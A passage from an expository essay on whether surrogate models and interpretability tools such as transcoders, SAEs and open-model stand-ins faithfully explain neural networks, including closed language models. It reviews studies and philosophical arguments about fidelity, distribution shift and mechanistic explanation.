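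One reader of the work asked for an input on which the outputs differ, and a simplified lookup table gives an example. The table has a feature for each of the four "true" cases, such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) for the case where only a and c are true, and it agrees with the network on all 16 true/false inputs. But if a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, then e is 2 and the network outputs 1, while every feature in the table is 0. A faithful surrogate would reproduce the network's output, even though it makes little logical sense when c and d are equal.

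The usual sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It treats a feature's outputs to different layers as one long vector, so writing equally to nine layers makes the vector only √9 = 3 times as long as writing to one. Using a separate feature in each of those layers would incur about nine times the penalty of a single feature writing to one layer. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the drawback. In one of their examples, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer version hid this interaction.

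Suggestive evidence of the same shortcut also appears in real models. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds differed on how the model completes a standard software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer version suggested that the model had simply memorised the text, while the ordinary version also contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model write "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. This favours the ordinary version, but nobody knows the true mechanism, and the study notes that the extra step could be an artefact of the ordinary transcoders.

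The Boolean transcoder matched its network on every input but still left out a step, so a high rate of matching outputs is weak evidence that a replacement model has captured every step. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) relies on this kind of evidence. It found no circuit of a certain type in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and ruled out a poor replacement model as the reason because the replacement matched the original on 98.7% of tokens.

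### Text from another distribution

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) directly tested how SAEs perform on text unlike their training data. They trained an SAE for the language model Qwen2.5-7B on educational web pages, and also used a published SAE for Llama-3.1-8B. They measured explained variance, which is like R² but compares an SAE's reconstruction with the model's internal activations. For each specialised type of text, they then trained a small second SAE on the errors of the first and added the two outputs.

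| Text | Qwen, original SAE | Qwen, with second SAE | Llama, original SAE | Llama, with second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.717–0.719 | 0.672 | 0.671–0.676 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

The Qwen SAE lost more than a third of its explained variance on Russian text, but both SAEs did nearly as well on the debates as on general text. As with R², these scores are only roughly comparable between rows. Comparisons within a row still show that the original SAEs missed structure that a few extra features could capture.

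The missing structure affected Qwen's predictions. When reconstructed activations replaced the real ones on Russian text, Qwen's cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 4.716 with the original SAE alone and 2.060 with the second SAE added.

Retraining the whole SAE on the new text is less satisfactory. It raised explained variance on the debates to 0.850, higher than the second SAE did, but lowered it on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained each of its SAEs on text from a single field. In that field, they explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma models. This approach is sensible if the researcher will use the SAE only in that field.

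The choice of training text can matter even when the subject matter stays the same. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trained SAEs on text the language model had generated, to try to exclude material unfamiliar to the model. These SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than SAEs trained on one collection of web text, but about as well as SAEs trained on another, so it is unclear how much the self-generated text helped.

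In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) examined a shift they could control precisely. They trained a small language model and its SAEs on simple stories without typos, then gave the model stories in which a growing share of the words contained one typo each. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features were active on average in the sixth of the model's eight layers. Reconstruction error also rose.

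Suresh and colleagues conclude that the language model infers spurious concepts from unfamiliar text. Their result also fits a simpler explanation. The SAE was trained on text without typos, so it has no feature for them and may have to approximate the new activations with a mixture of many features. The extra concepts would then come from the SAE, not the language model. Training a second SAE on text with typos and repeating the count would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the number of active features and the reconstruction error are useful warnings that an input may lie outside the SAE's domain, and researchers can check both without ground-truth labels.

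*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether SAE features help with a practical task under distribution shift. It trained simple classifiers to detect properties of a text from a model's activations, then evaluated them on eight data sets with altered inputs, such as text in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Classifiers built on SAE features should have transferred well if the features captured the underlying concepts, but they often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

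There is less evidence about transcoders, although circuit tracing depends on them. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* adapted transcoders for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B to three kinds of new text: web pages from a different period, company filings, and a data set designed to test for hallucination. On the hallucination data set, its method scored 0.963 on one measure of faithfulness, against 0.921 for Koriagin and colleagues' second SAE. On GPT-2, it beat every method that required further training, but on Pythia retraining was sometimes slightly better, for example 1.681 against 1.677 on the web pages. These comparisons help a researcher choose an adaptation method, but all the methods require text from the new distribution.

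### The case for partial explanations

Ameisen and colleagues describe the circuits in their graphs as partial, use the graphs to generate hypotheses, and test these hypotheses in the original model. This answers much of the criticism. For example, if suppressing the features for "Digital" in the original model makes "DAG" less likely, that result holds even if the transcoder reconstructs Russian text badly.

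The approach has also produced hypotheses that would otherwise have been hard to reach. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a circuit involved in answering questions about people. When the model recognises a name, such as Michael Jordan, the circuit suppresses features that promote declining to answer, but it doesn't do so for invented names. This suggests where to look when the model makes up facts about somebody. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. In that publication, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the work to biology, because the mechanisms of both language models and living things emerge without anyone designing them. Researchers can test one mechanism in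 a model without describing the whole model, just as a biologist can show that blocking an enzyme stops a reaction without describing the whole cell.

However, an intervention on one prompt supports a claim only about that prompt, and pushing a feature far below zero may put the network in a state that no real text would produce. A wider claim needs tests on a wider range of prompts. The study of software licences ran a small test of its present-tense verb features, using 20 new prompts that contained lists of such verbs and 20 that did not. The features were active where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the prompts without them. They are therefore a fairly reliable sign of such a list when they are active, but they missed nearly half of the lists, so an explanation that relies on them needs a narrower domain than their label suggests.

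## Open language models used to explain closed ones

Ameisen and colleagues could trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku because they work for the company that owns it. Most outsiders can only send text to a closed model through an API, which returns the output and sometimes a few probabilities. Many researchers therefore study smaller models with public weights as surrogates and hope that the findings also hold for closed models.

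An open language model used as a surrogate is too complex to read as a summary. Qwen2.5-14B has about 14 billion parameters, and explaining it is a research project in itself. If it fails to track a closed model, the cause can't be that it was simplified for readability, as a three-leaf decision tree is. Researchers also usually haven't fitted it to the closed model's outputs, so any agreement between the two comes from similarities in how developers built and trained them.

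In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ask when measurements on an open model can support claims about a closed one. They work at Meta, which makes some of the models in the study.

### Predictions, attributions and internal signals

The first level of agreement concerns predictions. For a true/false question, Chlenski and colleagues summarise a model's output by its log-odds:

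ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

Log-odds of 0 mean that the model gives both answers the same probability, and log-odds of 4 mean that it makes "true" about 55 times as likely as "false".

The second level concerns attributions. The attribution of a sentence is the change in log-odds when the researchers remove it from the prompt:

Δℓ = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence)

In an invented example, a model is given a passage about a bridge and the question "Can cars cross it?" One sentence in the passage mentions two lanes of road traffic, and another mentions a toll for drivers.

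| | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds with the full passage | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Log-odds without the sentence about lanes | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Log-odds without the sentence about the toll | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Attribution of the sentence about lanes | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Attribution of the sentence about the toll | 0.2 | 3.4 |

As in the two-feature example, the two models can give the same output for different reasons. Both answer "true" with the same confidence, but an analyst who used the open model to explain the closed one would name the wrong sentence as the basis for its answer. She would also wrongly expect the closed model to stay confident if the passage left out the toll.

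Removing one sentence at a time can also miss a reason that both models share. If either of two sentences is enough to make a model confident, removing just one changes little, so both sentences get attributions close to zero.

The third level is internal signals, which researchers can measure only in open models. A model's log-odds equal z · v, where z is the residual stream at the end of the network and v is a fixed direction that separates "true" from "false". An attribution therefore depends on how far removing a sentence moves z and how closely that movement aligns with v. Chlenski and colleagues compare these two quantities and the attention each sentence receives.

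At every level they measure agreement by r², the squared correlation between the two models' values. Unlike the R² that Eshbaugh used, r² ignores differences in scale. If one model's log-odds are always three times the other's, r² is 1. This suits the comparison because GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30 while those of Llama-3.1-8B stay below 10. But even when r² is high, an analyst cannot assume that the open model's values match the closed model's.

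### Results for eleven models

The study covers eleven models from four families. The researchers ran five open models themselves: Llama-3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other six, which they reached through APIs, were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. The researchers treated these Llama models as closed although their weights are public, so only half of the study's 30 open–closed pairs involve a model whose weights are secret.

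These are the median scores over all 55 pairs of models. ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so their scores use a generalisation of r² and are not directly comparable with the others.

| Benchmark | Task | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a true/false question about a passage | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| WinoGrande | Choose which of two options fills a blank | 0.22 | 0.15 |
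| ANLI (three rounds) | Decide whether one text supports or contradicts another | 0.44–0.53 | 0.27–0.31 |
| RACE | Answer a four-option question about a passage | 0.79 | 0.33 |

The main test is BoolQ, with 3,270 questions. On it, predictions agreed more closely than attributions in all 55 pairs of models. For pairs of one open and one closed model, median agreement was 0.67 on predictions and 0.40 on attributions. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions across all pairs dropped to 0.17.

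Random variation explains almost none of the shortfall. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five times. The open models gave identical results each time, while attributions from two runs of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.95. Correcting for this noise raised the median only from 0.451 to 0.455.

Some of the agreement does not depend on what the passage says. The researchers removed the question and parts of the instructions as well as passage sentences, and removing the question pushes both models away from whatever answer they gave. To measure this effect, they shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role, position and pair of answers. The shuffled attributions still had an r² of 0.175 with the other model's. For passage sentences alone, r² was 0.40 with the real attributions and 0.02 after shuffling, so the agreement on passage sentences is better evidence that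 the two models respond to the same content.

Attention was far more similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.90 when averaged over all heads and layers. But one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions, partly because attention can't be negative, while an attribution is negative when, for example, a sentence counts against "true". When the sign was ignored, attention explained about 20% of the variation over all segments and 14% on passage sentences. One model's attention therefore weakly predicts how much a sentence matters to another model, but barely predicts which way the sentence pushes the answer.

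Chlenski and colleagues describe an "access-validity inversion", in which signals that require access to a model's internals are more stable across models but less informative than removing text. This fits attention well but is too sweeping for the other signals. Removing a sentence from a passage shifts an open model's internal state, and the size of that shift explains about 43% of the variation in the size of another model's attribution to the sentence. An auditor could use these shifts to shortlist sentences to test on the closed model.

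### Questions with the same correct answer

The gap between 0.72 and 0.45 shrinks, and can reverse, when the researchers compare only questions with the same correct answer:

| BoolQ questions | Predictions | Attributions | Pairs in which predictions agree more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 | 19 of 55 |
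| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.21 | 0.56 | 3 of 55 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2 of 55 |

Two models that usually answer correctly both have high log-odds on true questions and low log-odds on false ones, and this alone produces a strong correlation between them. Suppose each model averages 5 on true questions and −5 on false ones, with equal numbers of each, and the two models' deviations from those averages have a variance of 4 and are uncorrelated. The correlation is then zero within each group but 25/(25 + 4) ≈ 0.86 over all questions, which gives an r² of 0.74.

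This effect mostly cancels out in attributions. Each attribution is the difference between two log-odds values on the same question, so the subtraction removes whatever the correct answer adds to both.

The pooled figure of 0.72 therefore mostly measures whether two models give the same answers. The figures near 0.2 may be too low, because keeping only the questions that both models get right narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower r². The same effect probably lowered r² for the poorest tenth in the housing data.

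Chlenski and colleagues conclude that "models that agree on what the answer is often disagree on why". This still holds after the correction, since an r² of 0.40 between open and closed models leaves most of the variation in attributions unexplained. But the difference between the two pooled scores is a poor measure of how much the models disagree. An early abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* also called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for carrying an explanation from one model to another. The later version says only that it is insufficient, which fits the last two rows better, since attributions there agree fairly well but log-odds hardly agree.

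Agreement on predictions can still help an analyst choose a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs of models, the ranking by agreement on predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by agreement on attributions. The ten pairs that include the smallest Qwen model probably account for part of this correlation, since that model agrees poorly with the others on both measures.

### Questions on which an open model can help

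Chlenski and colleagues propose a measure, support, for predicting which questions an open model can explain. Support is the largest amount by which any single sentence in the passage favours the model's own answer. They compute it from the open model alone. In the bridge example, the open model's support is 3.5.

They ranked the BoolQ questions by Qwen2.5-14B's support and checked whether the passage sentence with the largest effect on Qwen also had the largest effect on GPT-4o. It did on 82% of the questions in the top third and on 47% of the rest. Picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question matched GPT-4o on 63% of the top third, compared with 29% expected by chance. Results were similar for the other five models behind APIs and when Llama-3.1-8B was the surrogate.

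On the third of questions where Qwen was most confident, it typically had the same top sentence as the other model less often than on the rest (57% against 61%). Its confidence was therefore not a substitute for support, since a model can be confident without depending on any one sentence.

Support does not guarantee agreement. In the bridge example, both models have plenty of it but rely on different sentences. Support also works mainly for the answer "true". Passages usually state a true answer in one sentence, whereas "false" often depends on something the passage leaves out, which can't be tested by removing sentences. Qwen also doesn't explain mistakes that it doesn't share. When the closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, their top thirds of sentences overlapped by only 40–49%, no better than on the other questions.

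"Questions with high support" is a promising domain to start with. An analyst can identify these questions before querying the closed model, and the researchers tuned nothing to the targets. But they discovered and tested this domain on the same benchmark, so it still needs to be tested on different questions.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, report a more favourable result in a domain they check first. A LIME explanation can take 1,000 runs of the model, so explaining GPT-4o's outputs on 50 examples would take 50,000 runs and cost over $100. To save money, they produce LIME or SHAP explanations with a small open model and use them to explain GPT-4o. These reached over 90% of the fidelity of explanations produced by running GPT-4o itself, at about 11% of the cost.

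Two checks precede each explanation. First, for every task, a statistical test on up to 50 inputs must show that the small model's explanations are at least 90% as faithful as the large model's own. Then, for each input, the two models must give the same output. The first check therefore roughly selects for results above 90%. That percentage is relative to the large model's fidelity, so if GPT-4o's own explanation scored 0.70, the small model's would need only 0.63.

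The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Liu and colleagues test whether a borrowed explanation predicts the large model's outputs nearly as well as the large model's own explanation does. Chlenski and colleagues test whether the effects of individual sentences match, which matters more to someone who wants to know why the model gave an answer.

### Limits on claims about newer closed models

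All of these figures depend on the intervention. On 400 ANLI questions, Chlenski and colleagues replaced the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each question, with ten alternatives. Predictions became more similar across models, but the changes in log-odds were only weakly correlated between models, with an average r² of 0.09. A surrogate that predicts the effect of removing a sentence may therefore poorly predict the effect of new instructions. Neither intervention tests whether two models contain the same circuit, so the study can't show that a circuit from an open model also exists in GPT-4o.

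The method also needs log-probabilities for both answers, and the APIs in the study returned them for only the 19 most likely tokens. When a model was nearly certain of one answer, the other could be missing from the list. For pairs involving GPT-4.1, the typical BoolQ comparison lost a quarter of its segments this way, the ones on which the closed model was most confident.

Many newer closed models do not return log-probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, however, GPT-5.2 returns them if the user sets its reasoning effort to "none", while GPT-5 itself gives an error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" for the company's most capable model, but not "none", so the measurement is probably impossible on that model if the same rule applies.

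Turning reasoning off would also change what the analyst measures. With reasoning on, a model writes intermediate text before it answers and bases its answer on that text. Removing a sentence from the passage can change the reasoning as well as the final step, so attributions for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off may not describe the model with reasoning on.

An analyst without log-probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Removing the sentence about lanes lowered the open model's probability of "true" from 98% to 62%, and about 100 repeats before and after a removal would reveal a change that large. The same number of repeats could not distinguish log-odds of 20 from 10, because the answer would be "true" practically every time in both cases.

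Most uses of language models involve longer text, which has no obvious single number like the log-odds. As one workaround, Liu and colleagues score short generated answers by how similar their meaning is to the original answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that the tokens a model generates also become inputs to its later predictions. A sentence's attribution can therefore refer to its effect on the next token, given the text so far, or to its effect on the whole response, and the same attribution method gives different results for the two effects.

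A result can go out of date even for a single named model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical outputs in all five repeat runs, but its attributions had a correlation of only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier, because the model behind the API had changed. An auditor who relies on an open surrogate has to repeat the comparison with the closed model for each new claim, since the provider may change that model without telling her.

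## Whether a surrogate explains the system or only describes its outputs

Even when tests on a surrogate's stated domain find few mismatches with the black box, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the surrogate explains the black box or only describes its outputs compactly. The two-feature example is a useful test of their views because its surrogate matches all the outputs in the data but gives the wrong reason for them.

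### Replacing the black box

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read instead of building surrogates. She says explanations of a black box "must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original.

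This argument holds for a readable surrogate that matches the black box on every possible input, because the bank could use the surrogate instead. But a surrogate that differs from the black box on some inputs can still match it throughout a stated domain. Rudin also argues that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. That holds if nobody knows where the errors occur. The loan tree disagrees with the loan model on 7% of all applications but on only about 1% of applications from employees, so employees have more reason to rely on it than applicants in general.

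Rudin's argument about features is stronger. COMPAS is a proprietary model that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. If so, the case is the opposite of the bail experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, in which the black box used race and the surrogate left it out. In both cases, correlated features let a surrogate match the outputs without using the same inputs.

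Rudin would therefore call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. In the two-feature example, "yes when x1 ≥ 0" accurately summarizes the outputs in the data. Calling it a summary would discourage readers from concluding that the black box uses x1, but it might not stop them from expecting the trend to hold in new data, where agreement could fall to 50%.

Whether a readable model is available depends on the task. Rudin finds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. She reports that three if–then rules using only age and number of past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, about 2% of forms with two items contain a mistake. With 130 items, about 73% do, and explaining COMPAS would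 not correct those mistakes.

Readable models can also help people improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly. She accepts that some high-stakes task might require a black box, but has not encountered one in healthcare, criminal justice, energy or finance.

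Páez defends surrogates, but one of his examples supports Rudin's view. Jung and colleagues (2017) built a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Using only age and past failures to appear in court, it matched random forests that used 64 features. They fitted the checklist to court data, not to a black box's outputs, so it is the kind of model that Rudin recommends.

Replacing a black box with a readable model is a much weaker option for language models, since nobody has built a readable one with comparable abilities. An auditor or a refused applicant also cannot replace a bank's model, and Rudin points out that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers switched to a simple rule.

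### Policy extraction

A developer who cannot train a good readable model directly may still be able to extract one from a neural network. The technique is called policy extraction in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a cart with a pole balanced on it. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. The developer trains a network as the policy, fits a decision tree to its choices, and then replaces the network with the tree.

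Training the tree to copy the network's choices on the network's own runs is usually not enough. The tree will make small mistakes that lead to situations the network never reached, so it has no examples to follow there. The usual remedy is to let the tree act, record the situations it reaches, label each with the action the network would have chosen, and refit the tree. After several rounds, the training data cover the situations the tree reaches.

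A small tree is also much easier to verify than a network. Suppose the bank wants a guarantee that nobody with debt payments above 50% of income gets a loan. The loan tree has only one leaf that approves applications, and that leaf includes only applicants at or below 40%, so the guarantee holds for every possible application. It applies to the bank's actual decisions only if the bank replaces the loan model with the tree. For a controller, the proof also needs a description of how the cart and pole move, and the proof is only as reliable as that description.

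Once the tree is used in place of the network, only its performance on the task matters, not its fidelity to the network. In the two-feature example, the surrogate would be right on every new input even though it disagreed with the black box on half of them.

A simple model extracted from a network is not always more accurate than one trained directly on the data. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the extracted trees were more accurate than trees trained directly, but Eshbaugh's linear surrogate predicted insurance costs less well than an ordinary linear regression. A developer should therefore try both methods and compare their predictions with real outcomes.

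### Approximations and the evidence behind them

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates to scientific approximations such as Newton's laws, which engineers rely on even though relativity has shown that they are not exactly true. Such approximations predict well over a restricted domain but mislead a layperson who takes them as an account of how the system works. To trust a surrogate, a person must know where it is reliable, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. An expert who knows these limits can use the surrogate to make her own explanations by changing an input and reading off the new output.

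They borrow a classification from the philosopher Mary Hesse. A property of a model is a positive analogy if it is known to match the target, a negative analogy if it is known not to, and a neutral analogy if nobody knows. In the two-feature example, the outputs on the diagonal are a positive analogy. The dependence on x1 is a neutral analogy until somebody runs the black box at (1, −1) and finds that it doesn't match, which makes it a negative analogy. Most properties of most surrogates are neutral, and a fidelity score can easily make them look positive.

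The comparison with physics makes surrogates look a little better than they are. Relativity multiplies Newton's value for momentum by 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres a second, roughly the Earth's speed around the Sun, the correction is about five parts in a billion. Physicists can therefore work out where Newton's laws are accurate enough without testing every speed. An analyst usually has no such theory for her surrogate tree's error, so she has to estimate it by running both the tree and the black box. Mittelstadt and colleagues complained that researchers generally avoided such testing. The certified boxes of Havasi and colleagues now do part of it, but only for small regions.

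The philosopher Emily Sullivan also emphasises evidence in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, where she asks whether scientists can learn about the world from models whose workings they do not understand. She argues that they can, and that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target.

Her central example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counter sit on a checkerboard, and a counter moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. This shows how mild preferences could segregate a city without institutional racism, but not that they did so in any real city. Researchers tested that claim years later and found limited support.

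A surrogate is instead a readable model of an opaque target, but it needs the same kind of link to that target. The rule "x1 ≥ 0" shows how the black box could produce its outputs, but even perfect fidelity does not show that the black box produces them that way, just as a good prediction does not establish a cause. Sullivan gives the example of a classifier of photographs from dating sites. Given a set of pictures of one gay man and one straight man, it identified which was which 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although the classifier also relied on grooming and on how people pose.

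Sullivan's demand for evidence also applies to surrogates, where a single run at (1, −1) can refute the rule on x1. Her tolerance for hidden workings applies less well. She notes that a climate scientist need not know whether a program computes factorials iteratively or recursively, but this is because the scientist wants to understand the climate. The difference can matter to someone who wants to understand the program itself. An iterative program multiplies as it goes, whereas a simple recursive one stores all its multiplications before doing any. Both give the same answers for small numbers, but for a large enough number the recursive program may run out of memory while the iterative one keeps running. A surrogate fitted to answers for small numbers would not reveal this. Sullivan herself accepts that hidden workings can prevent people from understanding how a model works.

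Learning about the world from a surrogate requires two links, one from the surrogate to the black box and another from the black box to the world. Sullivan describes a system trained on the records of about 700,000 patients that had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, which suggests that the system partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests. A surrogate could describe such a system perfectly and still reveal little about disease.

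### Understanding as something people can do

Páez accepts that a surrogate's target is another model, and concludes that two common defences of simplified models in science do not apply to surrogates. The first defence is that the full calculation is too hard, and that the missing detail will be restored later. Restoring all the detail of a surrogate, however, would turn it into the black box. The second defence is that the model leaves out only factors that make no difference to the phenomenon. A surrogate's maker cannot claim this, because many surrogates can be equally accurate while using different features.

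Páez therefore judges surrogates as tools for understanding. On his account, a person understands a system if she can use it, change its outputs and correctly infer what would happen if things were different. A simple tree can help her do this even though it is strictly false, and how simple it should be depends on who will use it. The surrogate must still approximate the black box to a reasonable degree, and user studies must show that people can interpret it. The second condition is demanding by the standards of the field. In a survey he cites, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated one popular type of explanation included a user study.

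These conditions are weaker than the account of understanding behind them. The rule "x1 ≥ 0" approximates the black box perfectly on the data, and anyone can follow it. But someone who reasoned from it would be wrong about what happens when only x1 changes, so by Páez's standard they would not understand the black box. Researchers could detect this in user studies by checking people's "what if" answers against the black box instead of the surrogate.

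Páez attributes the large number of equally good surrogates to the lack of a known ground truth. This is too pessimistic for questions about inputs and outputs, because an analyst who can run the black box can use its outputs as the ground truth.

Páez expects patients to benefit most from the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from their diabetes model. The tree shows, for example, that lower cholesterol and less tobacco can move a patient into the low-risk class. But it also puts some patients with nail fungus in that class, and nail fungus does not prevent diabetes. Páez acknowledges that surrogates do not supply causal information and can only suggest relationships to investigate. A patient should therefore treat the tree as a source of questions for her doctor, not as advice.

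### Real parts and a causal chain

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal workings, expect more of an explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation to concern the network itself rather than a product built around it, cite parts that really exist, give an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and be falsifiable. An ordinary surrogate tree does not meet these criteria, because its splits need not correspond to anything inside the network.

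They define explanatory faithfulness, which is close to what earlier sections called mechanistic faithfulness, as follows. An explanation E is faithful to a model M over a data distribution D to the extent that, at each layer i,

sᵢ(x) ≈ xᵢ for inputs x drawn from D

Here sᵢ(x) is the activation that E predicts at layer i, and xᵢ is M's actual activation there. Comparing activations is a stricter test than comparing outputs, but it still depends on D.

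Suppose the black box in the two-feature example is a two-layer network whose first layer stores h = x2 and whose second layer outputs "yes" when h ≥ 0. A researcher wrongly claims that the first layer stores x1. The features are equal on the available data, so her explanation predicts the activations perfectly at both layers. Intervening inside the network does not expose the mistake either. If she sets h to −1, the output becomes "no", as her explanation predicts.

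She can find the mistake by changing x1 alone or by reading the weights, which show no connection from x1 to h. Requiring a causal chain without gaps therefore rules out an explanation that passes the comparison of activations. Reading the weights also lets her extrapolate in this case, because once she has traced every connection, she knows that the network outputs "yes" exactly when x2 ≥ 0, for any input.

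Nobody can do this by hand for a network with billions of weights, so researchers have to summarise. They usually use data to decide what to leave out, as Ameisen and colleagues did when they filtered connections by which features occur together. The explanation then extrapolates only as long as the omitted parts stay unimportant. For large networks, the criteria make extrapolation easier to test but don't guarantee it. If an explanation specifies intermediate steps, researchers can find errors in those steps on a new input even when the output is right, which they can't do with an ordinary surrogate.

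Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and the activations respond properly to interventions, it would be a miracle if the explanation were not roughly true. They adapt this from a well-known argument that scientific theories must be approximately true because they make successful new predictions. Success on familiar data is much less surprising, since correlation alone explains the perfect record in the two-feature example. Even a match on every relevant input can mislead. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers of a small Boolean network while skipping one of the network's steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that current statistical tests may provide evidence of faithfulness that is much too weak.

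An explanation that cites real parts of a system is not necessarily useful. A complete record of a network's calculations on an input proves what the output is, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not count it as a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They also accept that the best explanation depends on the reader's existing concepts and what she wants to do with it, which brings them closer to Páez than their criteria suggest.

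### Theories that change with the evidence

The file that Müller and colleagues propose, with its surrogate and record of observations, follows constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory must fit what people can observe but need not be literally true about what they cannot. They do not claim to know the "true reasoning" of a black box. On this view, accepting a theory means believing that it fits and committing to use it and revise it when it fails. If two theories fit equally well, a scientist may choose the more useful one.

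The final abalone surrogate had 20 boxes, each using at most three of the seven measurements, and it matched all 4,177 recorded outputs. It needed 187 updates, about one for every 22 observations. That average includes the early stage, when most cases were new, so a user would learn more from the recent rate. The neural network was right on only 64% of its validation data, but this does not count against the surrogate, which is a theory of the network rather than of abalone.

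Whether the proposal rejects the rule in the two-feature example depends on what "fit" means. Müller and colleagues require agreement with all available observations, so the rule "x1 ≥ 0" passes until somebody records a case in which the features differ. Van Fraassen's own stricter standard requires agreement with everything observable, whether or not anyone has observed it. The rule never met that standard, because anyone with access can run the black box at (1, −1) and observe the output. No finite record can prove that a surrogate meets the stricter standard, but adopting that standard would give the people who maintain the file a reason to look for failures rather than wait for them to turn up.

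Choosing by usefulness is risky while such cases remain untested. Suppose x1 is an applicant's savings and x2 is her age. She would find the rule about savings more useful because she can save more but can't change her age, yet that rule is the wrong one. The file's keepers would protect her better if they ran the black box on every change they suggested to an applicant and recorded the result.

The proposal assumes that the black box stays fixed. A retrained model needs a new theory, although its maintainers can reuse the old inputs as test cases. This restriction is sensible, but it rules out many models served through APIs.

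### Where the views part

All of these writers have grounds to reject "x1 ≥ 0" as an explanation once somebody has run the black box at (1, −1) and seen the rule fail. They would disagree more about the correct rule, "x2 ≥ 0", if an analyst had fitted it using only the inputs and outputs of a network with millions of parameters and knew that it held for every input. Páez could call it an explanation because it answers any question about how the output depends on the inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could not call it a mechanistic explanation, because it mentions no part of the network. Rudin would presumably use the rule in place of the network.

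An applicant who wants to know what would change the decision needs only the surrogate's rule, not an account of the network's layers. An engineer who wants to edit the network or predict the effect of retraining it needs to know about its parts. The difference between predicting outputs and describing the mechanism matters more when nobody knows whether the rule holds everywhere, which is the usual case. Tests of outputs then support a claim about the distribution the analyst sampled, while evidence about the mechanism can give some reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere.

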